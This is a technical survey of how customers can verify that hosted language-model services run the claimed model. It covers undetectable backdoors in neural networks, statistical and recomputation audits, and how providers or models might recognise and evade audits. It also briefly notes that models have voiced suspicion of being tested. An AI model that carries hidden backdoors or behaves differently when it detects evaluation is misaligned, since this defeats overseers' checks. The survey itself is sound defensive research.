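In the black-box result, even someone who has the full description of the backdoored model can't efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original. They may still be able to see that the model contains something suspicious, so the result doesn't count as white-box. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that watching other people use it doesn't help anyone produce new inputs that trigger it.

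In the white-box results, the trainer may run exactly the declared algorithm and data, tampering only with the random numbers that go into the first layer.

"Undetectable" here means that no test a verifier with limited computing time can run does meaningfully better than guessing. Checking the model's accuracy is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because ordinary data almost never contain an input that triggers it, so q in the formula for spot checks is close to zero. If M itself contains the backdoor, a provider can break its promise about behaviour even if its other claims are all true and it serves the right weights under the right specification.

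### A limit on time instead of a limit on algorithms

Unlike Rice's theorem, the backdoor theorems are about fixed, finite models, which a verifier with unlimited time could test on every input. They also go further than the worst-case NP-completeness results, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can efficiently produce a hard case on purpose.

Unlike Rice's theorem, these results depend on unproven assumptions. If P equalled NP, one-way functions wouldn't exist and the assumptions behind all three theorems would be false. The theorems also describe what happens as n grows, so they don't by themselves establish how many hours of analysis a particular model would withstand.

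*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a backdoor can be nearly undetectable even to a test with unlimited computing time. In the networks studied, the first layer compresses n input numbers into m. Honest and backdoored models then have such similar distributions that no test can distinguish them with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a compression of 10,000 to 1, that is about one percentage point.

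The backdoor lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. Honestly trained models also contain such pairs, and a verifier with unlimited time could find them by exhaustive search. The only difference is that the backdoored model's trainer already knows how to find them, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for anyone else. I think this is the most troubling version of the result for a verifier, because the verifier can't learn what the trainer knows by inspecting the weights.

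### Controlling the randomness

If the trainer cheats only through its random numbers, a verifier can try to remove its control over them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three options: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of which is honest, generate them jointly. The same options should work against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which also depends only on the randomness of the first layer.

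Any of these must come with a proof that the trainer followed the agreed algorithm, and producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. A bigger difficulty is that there must be an agreed algorithm. This requirement makes sense when a customer rents computing power to train a model of its own design, but the hospital is buying the provider's expertise, and the provider decides how to train. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave the hospital's harder case open. The remedy also comes too late for a model that already exists.

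Training the model a little further may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that every network of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, has an equivalent that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. The equivalent is one layer deeper and larger only by a constant factor. An inspector would at least notice that training had no effect. Their paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

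### Repairing a model without finding the fault

A verifier who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. One method is to add random noise to the input many times and average the model's answers. For models whose output lies between −1 and 1, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that the averaged model g satisfies

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

where σ is the size of the noise and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two inputs. With σ = 100, changing an input by a distance of 1 moves the answer by at most 0.04, whatever the trainer did to the model. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the answers less accurate, and a trainer who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

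Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed a more ambitious approach, which they compare to washing one's hands to remove germs without seeing them. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 17 + 25, one can pick a random number, say 40, and use the program to compute 17 + 40, then 25 − 40, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result gives 42 almost every time, even if the program gives the wrong answer for 17 + 25.

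The same principle can protect a model. To find the answer for a given input, the defender queries the suspect model at random inputs, where an accurate model is mostly right, and works out the answer from those results. The defender never relies on the model's direct answer to the given input, because a trainer could have corrupted it. The repaired model must be essentially the same as one from a distribution that the defender fixed independently of the suspect model. The defender needs evidence that the suspect model is accurate on average, which a modest random sample can provide, but needs no security assumption about it.

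The defence needs an assumption about the truth that the model is supposed to predict. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have methods for truths close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their basic method for linear formulas with n inputs requires the suspect model to be 20n times more precise than the answer the defender wants, or 20,000 times more precise for 1,000 inputs.

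Some assumption like this is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the defender knows nothing about the structure of the truth, querying the suspect model has no real advantage over learning from random examples. Cleaning the model would then take about as much work as training a new one. I don't see how the hospital could use any of these methods, since nobody has a simple formula for the correct summary of a patient's notes.

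### How far the theorems reach today's language models

The black-box theorem covers any model, so it is a good reason not to conclude from a model's replies alone that it has no backdoor. The white-box theorems of 2022 cover networks with one hidden layer and a random, untrained first layer, whereas language models have many layers, all of them trained. Even for the networks those theorems cover, Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find input changes that work better than the trainer's, so the key gives its owner no special power.

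Their own theorem extends to deep networks but requires a first layer with random, frozen weights, later layers that don't magnify or shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Ordinary language models don't have such a first layer, though text easily meets the condition on inputs.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) presents backdoors for language models that are both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The construction assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. The theorem requires the honest training procedure to end by obfuscating the model too, so it does not apply to a provider whose declared procedure has no such step. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions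 as far from practical.

None of these theorems proves that a language model trained in the usual way can hide a backdoor from someone who holds its weights, but they also don't give the verifier a test that would rule one out. Anyone who claims that an inspection has ruled out a backdoor should have to prove it.

Defenders are better placed against one common attack, in which someone plants a backdoor in a model only by mislabelling some of its training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that the rule deciding which inputs trigger such a backdoor can't be both easy to install and infeasible to reconstruct. If training can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the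 rule was easy to learn, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded, and when it was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a backdoor, not discovering that one exists, and a verifier who has never seen the backdoor in use won't have labelled examples of its triggers. The theorem is most useful against outsiders who tamper with training data. A provider that trains its own model also chooses the random numbers and can edit the weights directly, and the theorem covers neither of these.

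## What can be learned by querying the system from outside?

Most customers cannot inspect a service's code or weights, so they have to judge it by its replies. A single reply proves little, because sampling is partly random. But a provider that runs the claimed model under the agreed specification should produce the same distribution of replies as any other correct copy. A verifier can therefore collect many replies from the provider and from a trusted copy, and test whether the two distributions are equal.

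Auditors usually set the false-alarm rate of such a test at 5%. The test's power is the chance that it flags a provider whose replies follow a different distribution.

The verifier also needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model with published weights, such as Meta's Llama. For a closed model, the verifier has to use the developer's official API as the reference. That is enough to check a reseller, but the verifier can only compare the developer's replies with the developer's own earlier ones.

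### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how far apart two distributions are with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let x and x′ be two independent replies from the reference, y and y′ two from the provider, and k a function, called a kernel, that scores how similar two replies to the same prompt are. Then

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

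where E stands for the average over random draws. If the provider is honest, its replies resemble the reference replies exactly as much as those resemble one another, and the terms cancel.

For a prompt with a one-word answer, k can be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference answers "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" half the time, and the provider's model answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two provider answers match with probability 0.68, and a reference answer matches a provider answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

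For longer replies Gao and colleagues use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

k(x, y) = Σᵢ 1{xᵢ = yᵢ}

The Hamming kernel can miss a difference between two models. Suppose one model writes "red bus" or "blue car", each half the time, and another writes "red car" or "blue bus", also each half the time. Both models use each word equally often in each position, so the MMD is zero, although they never give the same reply. A kernel that counted only identical replies would detect any difference with enough samples. But a small sample of 50-token replies may not contain two identical ones, and the Hamming kernel detects most ordinary differences with far fewer samples.

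Even an honest provider's sample won't give an MMD of exactly zero, so the verifier has to know how large a value chance alone produces. A permutation test answers that:

1. Compute the MMD between the reference replies and the provider's replies.
2. Pool the replies to each prompt, split them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and compute the MMD again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 1,000.
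4. Flag the provider if fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD as large as the real one.

If both sets of replies come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "provider" carry no information. The real split is then equivalent to a random split, so it has only a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues had five models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text by up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten replies per snippet, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as coming from a particular service. Power varied widely. Commercial APIs often return plain text instead of tokens, which makes the comparison harder. With plain text, the test always caught a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B but caught an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that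 flagged providers at random.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, across nine providers and four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. To allow for the common use of 16-bit precision, they flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both Meta's full-precision weights and a 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. They disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and state that no provider knew of the results before publication.

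These failures show that there is a difference, but not what caused it. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the samples suggested that Perplexity's replies varied less than they should, and a lower temperature could produce the same pattern even with the right weights.

### A test that asks each question once

An audit that sends the same prompts over and over is easy to recognise. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, moved the repetition to the verifier's own machine. For each prompt, the verifier obtains one reply from the provider and generates 100 from the trusted copy. The verifier then scores every reply by how unexpected its words are to the reference model: each token gets its place in the model's list of likely next tokens, with 1 for the likeliest,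 and the score is the average logarithm of those places. The provider's reply gets a rank among the reference replies,

r = (number of reference scores below it + U · number of ties) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

An honest provider's reply is one more draw from the same distribution as the other 100. It is equally likely to take any place when the 101 are ordered by score, so its rank r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for every prompt, whatever its distribution of scores. Over many prompts, an honest provider's ranks should therefore spread out evenly. A quantized model that chooses unlikely words slightly too often will have too many ranks near 1.

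The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the ranks are. It sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and compares each one with the value it would have if the spacing were perfect:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The verifier flags the provider if ω² is larger than 95% of the values that chance would produce. Evenly spread ranks don't quite prove that the models are the same, since two models could write different texts with the same distribution of scores.

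Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test on real user questions, giving each method 100 API calls. They had a substitute produce between 0% and 100% of the replies and averaged each test's power over all these shares. A test that flagged 5% of providers at random would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
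| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test does better on 4-bit copies, but it detects 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma no better than random flagging. An 8-bit copy still saves the provider half the memory that a 16-bit copy needs. Larger changes are much easier to find. The rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when Zhu and colleagues added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

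The test requires the reference model's weights, because the verifier has to run that model and read its token probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also didn't try the test against a provider that knows exactly how the test works.

### What happens when the provider tries not to be caught

In a paper first released in April 2025, Cai and colleagues tested several methods against providers that swap models and hide it as well as they can. They trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its quantized copy, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

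Benchmark scores were hardly more useful. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 77.8% after 8-bit quantization. Gemma 2 9B scored 71.9% with and without quantization. Some scores fell further, as when Llama 3 8B dropped from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems. But temperature also affects scores, so a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature could attribute a low score to that setting.

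The MMD test was run on replies from two 70-billion-weight Llama models mixed with replies from their 8-bit copies. When a fifth of the replies came from the copy, the test's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the copy. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, but their median also covered watermarks and 4-bit copies, which are easier to detect.

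The formula for the MMD shows why mixing in a substitute's replies makes detection so much harder. If a share q of replies comes from a substitute, the distance between the provider and the reference is q² times the distance between the substitute and the reference. At q = 20%, only 4% of the distance remains, and the verifier needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect it. A verifier who could judge each reply perfectly, as the spot-check arithmetic assumed, would need 14 replies for a 95% chance of catching the same provider. A statistical test can't judge replies one by one, because no single reply is visibly wrong.

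### Log probabilities

Some APIs return token probabilities, usually as logarithms. These depend directly on the weights, so they reveal much more about the model than the words do. Cai and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that these probabilities could reliably expose quantization or a small version change if the verifier had a trusted copy of the model. But they also cautioned that the values fluctuated between software versions and chips, and that a provider could stop returning them.

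In the abstract of the later version, for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Cai and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that methods based on log probabilities fail because production systems naturally vary, and they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable".

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) finds that the same noisy log probabilities, once averaged, are still steady enough to reveal changes in a served model at low cost. The method repeatedly requests a single token of output, averages the log probabilities across requests, and compares the averages over time.

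The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Averaging removes noise that varies from one request to the next, but not a constant difference between the provider's software and the verifier's. That difference complicates comparing a service with a trusted copy, whereas it affects both measurements equally when a service is compared with its own past. Log probabilities can therefore show that a service has changed since last month, but they are weaker evidence that it ran the right model to begin with.

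### Fingerprints for resellers

Many customers buy access through a reseller, often called a relay, which passes requests on to a model that another company runs. The relay decides where each request goes, so it can profit by charging for an expensive model and forwarding the request to a cheap one. The verifier does not have the expensive model's weights and can only use the official API for comparison.

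*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. All good models give the same answer about well-known facts, and on very obscure ones a model guesses differently each time. For some facts in between, a model keeps repeating one answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models tend not to give. In a comparison of four models, each repeated its own recorded answers to such questions 84 to 93% of the time, while the others matched them 44 to 79% of the time.

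The verifier first collects questions that the official API answers consistently under different settings. It then asks the official API these questions again, measures how often the answers differ from the recorded ones, and calculates a cautious upper limit p₀ on the API's error rate. Next, it sends the same questions to the relay. If k of the relay's n valid answers differ from the record, the verifier computes the chance that a service with error rate p₀ would produce at least k mismatches, and flags the relay if that chance is below 5%. If p₀ is 15% and the relay gives 100 valid answers, the verifier flags it at 22 or more mismatches.

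Fang and colleagues tried every substitution among 16 commercial endpoints that would make commercial sense for a relay. Their test caught all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 honest controls. In simulations, it caught 95% of relays that diverted only 15% of their requests. When they audited 28 real endpoints on six relay platforms, seven differed from the official service, and most of those were advertised as premium closed models. Auditing a relay that sells OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the verifier has prepared the questions.

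All 155 substitutes were different models, which differ from the claimed model far more than a quantized copy does. The test therefore suits the most profitable fraud for a relay, which is serving a different model. Fang and colleagues present the seven flagged endpoints as grounds for further investigation, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

### When an honest provider fails

A false accusation can ruin a small provider, and false accusations are common when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve a substitute model, and a test detects 77% of the substitutes but also flags 5% of the honest endpoints. It flags about 39 substitutes and 48 honest endpoints, so more than half of the endpoints it flags are honest.

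The 5% used in that calculation covers only chance variation between two systems with identical specifications. A harmless difference can easily make a test flag a system too, as Zhu and colleagues found when they audited Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service. The MMD test flagged it every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21% of the time. The rank test, which doesn't compare characters, had never shown much wrong.

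In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how system prompts affect tests for a change of model. They took five small models and changed only the system prompt, leaving the weights and sampling settings alone. The new prompt was a blank space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. A test that detects only changes of model should pass all 15 combinations, but the MMD test flagged ten and the rank test flagged eight. The blank space alone made the MMD test flag three of the five models. Such changes are common in practice, since 44% of the 75 endpoints they scanned on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, departed from the model's official template.

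Their alternative is to test a model's actions instead of its words. They give the model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three calendar programs with different names, and record which one it picks. Models have stable preferences in these choices. An audit sends 50 requests for each of 20 such situations and costs less than a dollar. It applies the MMD with a kernel that equals 1 when two requests concern the same situation and lead to the same choice. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and flagged only one of 15 harmless system prompt changes.

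On nine commercial endpoints, the tool test flagged two, the rank test seven and the MMD test eight. Nobody outside the companies knows what those endpoints were running, so the disagreement doesn't show which test was right. The tool test can also miss partial substitution. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the mixture passed once half of the requests went to GPT-4o.

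If a test rejects a provider's model because of a hidden system prompt, whether that rejection is false depends on what the provider claimed. Zhu and colleagues count detecting a hidden prompt as a success, while Wang and colleagues count it as an error. Both are reasonable. The hospital's output claim includes the system prompt in the specification, so a provider that secretly adds instructions has broken it even if the weights are right, and a test that ignores system prompts would miss this. A customer who only wants to know whether a relay sells the real GPT-4o needs a test that does ignore them.

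*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines services that write and run code for customers. Providers often change the sampling settings, the system prompt or the amount of reasoning, and may be fully entitled to do so. Lu and colleagues audited an honest service running the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Each of the six existing methods they tried, including all the text, fact and tool tests above, wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. With reasoning switched off, the MMD and rank tests flagged it in every audit. In one configuration with reasoning switched on, the knowledge-boundary test flagged it in 67.5% of audits.

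Collecting more evidence makes false accusations more common. When Lu and colleagues compared open models against a single default configuration, the average rate of false accusations rose from 24% to 37% as they went from one batch of tasks to four. Changing the configuration does alter the replies, and a larger sample detects that difference more reliably. The test correctly detects a change, but it doesn't show whether the model changed, which is what the customer wanted to know.

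A more tolerant threshold doesn't help either, because three of the honest configurations moved the service's behaviour further from the default than three altered versions of the weights did. A threshold loose enough to pass every honest configuration caught only 26% of substitutes on average.

Lu and colleagues therefore make the list of permitted configurations part of the provider's claim. The verifier tests the service against each configuration on the list and flags it only if it fails every test. An honest provider is using one of the listed configurations and will fail the test for that one at most 5% of the time, so the risk of a false accusation is at most 5% however long the list is. Gao and colleagues had already applied this logic to two levels of precision.

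Every configuration added to the list gives a dishonest provider another chance to pass, so Lu and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence and require that a single configuration explain all of it. No single kind of evidence is enough. Even with the full list, the MMD test separated every substitute from the genuine model for five closed models, but did worse than chance on a version of Qwen3.5-27B altered to stop it refusing requests. The tool test had nearly the opposite results. Given a randomly chosen honest audit and a randomly chosen audit of a substitute, the combined method ranks the substitute as more suspicious over 99% of the time on average, compared with less than 77% for each of the older methods.

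This approach suits the hospital well if it can get the list into the contract. The hospital needs reference replies for every configuration, which are easy enough to get with open weights. With a closed model, it would depend on the developer to offer each configuration through the official API.

### Tests that the system can recognise

All of these tests cover only the inputs that the verifier tried. In the audits by Gao and colleagues, Amazon's endpoint for Llama 3 8B passed on Wikipedia text and programming problems but failed on ordinary dialogue. A verifier who had used only the first two kinds of prompt would have cleared it. A failed test shows that a difference exists somewhere, but when a system passes, other prompts or a larger number of them might still reveal one.

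As with spot checks, the results apply to ordinary traffic only if the provider can't recognise the audit and treat it differently.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had equipped nearly half a million diesel cars, including models from as early as 2009, with software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars ran their full emissions controls during a test and emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratories' measurements were correct but didn't show how the cars behaved for their owners. The discrepancy came to light after researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads.

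The equivalent for an AI service is an audit that looks like normal use. Zhu and colleagues draw their prompts from real conversations for this reason, and Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions for each model. Wang and colleagues trained a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's choice of tools. The cheap model passed on the situations it had trained on but failed on new ones, so an auditor who keeps some questions private has an advantage. None of these methods is a guarantee, and Fang and colleagues state that theirs offers no cryptographic security against a relay that recognises every question.

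With the provider's help, a verifier can test ordinary output instead of asking special questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the short summaries of reasoning some services show beside their answers. Before the service opens, an auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries favour a secret set of words. Anyone holding the key can later test the summaries that customers receive in normal use. But the test covers only the summary, and the hospital relies on the answer. If one model writes the summaries and another the answers, a valid summary does not show which model wrote the answer.

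In the Volkswagen case, engineers wrote the rule that detected the test, but a language model may detect a test without anyone having intended it to. Some models have already generated text during evaluations expressing suspicion that they were being tested.

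## Can the verifier settle it by running the computation again?

A verifier who holds the model's weights can rerun a recorded request on the same model with the same settings and check whether the result matches, rather than only compare the statistics of replies. Two honest runs often differ because computer arithmetic is inexact, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the provider departed from the specification. The verifier has to distinguish harmless differences from those caused by such a departure.

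### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions can change the total. With three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals.

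A language model computes almost every number by adding up a long list of products. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most models, splits each sum among many cores and then combines the parts. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish is rarely why results vary, though it is a common explanation. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same bits every time.

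Results differ between runs mainly because batch size varies. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the fastest way to split the sums depends on how many requests are in the batch. The server would return the same results if it were given exactly the same set of requests. But a customer doesn't know how busy the server is, so the results seem random to them.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

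Any single token rarely changes when a computation is run again. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five open models at temperature zero and found that batch size changed 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the point where the two runs diverged. The changes tended to occur where the top two candidate tokens had almost equal logits. Even so, if each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, two honest runs would produce identical 500-token answers only about 8% of the time.

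A verifier who generated a fresh answer and compared the two texts would therefore constantly accuse honest providers. Verifiers usually run the model over the provider's text instead. At each position, they check which token the specified computation would have produced after the tokens the provider reported, so a harmless change at one position doesn't spoil the comparison at later ones.

This is also faster than generating the answer again. Generation takes one pass through the model per token, because each token depends on the ones before it. When the text is already known, the model can process all the tokens in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times as many tokens per second.

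### Token-DiFR: checking each token against a shared seed

At temperatures above zero, a model could legitimately have produced many different tokens. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, rules out most of these alternatives by fixing the random seed. It relies on the sampling rule described earlier.

1. The customer sends a seed with the request, and the provider uses it to generate the noise.
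2. The verifier runs the claimed model over the prompt and the reply, which gives the logits ℓ_i at every position.
3. The verifier recreates the noise g_i from the seed and finds the token with the largest total, ℓ_i + T · g_i. Call this expected token e.
4. If the provider reported token r, the score at that position is

(ℓ_e + T · g_e) − (ℓ_r + T · g_r)

5. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with the range that honest runs produce.

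Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.9, the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.5, and the temperature is 1. Their totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the verifier expects the second token. The score is 0 if the provider reports the second token and 0.3 if it reports the first. Rounding could explain a score of 0.3 only if it changed the gap between the two logits by at least that much. In honest runs of two models with 8 billion weights, only about one token in 1,000 scored that high.

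Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. They report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between provider and verifier, but their detailed results show lower rates in some configurations. Honest runs of the two smaller models matched on 99% of tokens, while those of the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, matched on only 97 or 98% when the GPU setup differed and 95% when the serving software differed.

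A high match rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because there is often only one likely next token. Copies with 4-bit weights still matched on 92 or 93% of tokens, and runs with the wrong seed matched on 76 to 85%. The verifier has to detect a faulty provider by the number and size of the mismatches, which take many tokens to measure.

The table below shows how well Token-DiFR separated faulty runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The KV cache stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

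| Departure from the specification | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, which is less than a page of text. A verifier who can accept few false alarms needs more tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only false-alarm rates below 1%, the figure for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000.

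The small change in temperature was hard to detect because honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B vary so much. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch. Honest runs on two types of GPU differed enough to hide the change, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider.

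The other difficult case was a simulated bug that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and instead picked at random between the top two candidates. Averaging all the scores hid these few errors, but a version of the score that counted only the rarest and largest mismatches detected the bug reliably with 10,000 tokens.

The verifier also has to decide which differences are harmless. One honest setup, which ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on Hugging Face's software, differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest group because including it would have meant tolerating that much quantization too, though another verifier could reasonably choose to include it.

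Using the seed makes the check much harder to fool. A simpler score, the average improbability of the provider's tokens under the reference model, needs no seed and detected both the temperature change and the bug. But Karvonen and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could disguise a quantized model so well that this score did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

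At temperature zero there is no noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this to audit five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. The scores of Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the 16-bit reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

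Such an audit gives little evidence about requests at other temperatures, which a provider could handle differently. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier must control the seed and have a description of the provider's sampling code. Karvonen and colleagues also haven't tested their method on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. They outline an extension, but the provider would have to record how it arrived at each token.

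### Fingerprints of internal activations

Comparing tokens is a coarse check, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same ones. Its activations change a little at every position, so a verifier who can compare them needs far less text. But activations take up a lot of storage. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, calculate that storing only the final layer's activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens to a 70-billion-weight Llama model would take 6.7 terabytes.

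TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations in the final layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. An ordinary hash would also be small enough, but rounding would change it and make honest providers fail. TOPLOC stores the positions and sizes of the activations as the 128 coefficients of a polynomial, at two bytes each. This works because exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through any 128 points with different positions. The whole fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the final-layer activations of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

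The verifier runs the model over the text and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. The provider fails the check if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent (the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size), or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125.

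Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests, but the changes they tested were large. They found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight fine-tuning or small prompt edits to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses minor deviations such as quantization.

Activation-DiFR, an alternative, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the provider and verifier both know. This compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The verifier then measures the distance between the provider's compressed numbers and its own. The method needed only two tokens to recognise 4-bit quantization, and 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It also works without a shared seed.

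Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. A model's activations at any position depend only on its weights and the text up to that point. Anyone who has the model can compute correct activations for a newspaper article, or for a summary that another model wrote. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that closing it would require checking the sampling step, which Token-DiFR does.

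Fingerprints remove much of the financial motive for cheating, as Karvonen and colleagues argue, because a provider can't compute a valid one without running the real model. Some of the motive remains because processing a finished text costs less than generating it. The hospital would be safer asking for both a fingerprint, to catch small changes in the computation, and a seed, to establish that the summary is the one M would have written.

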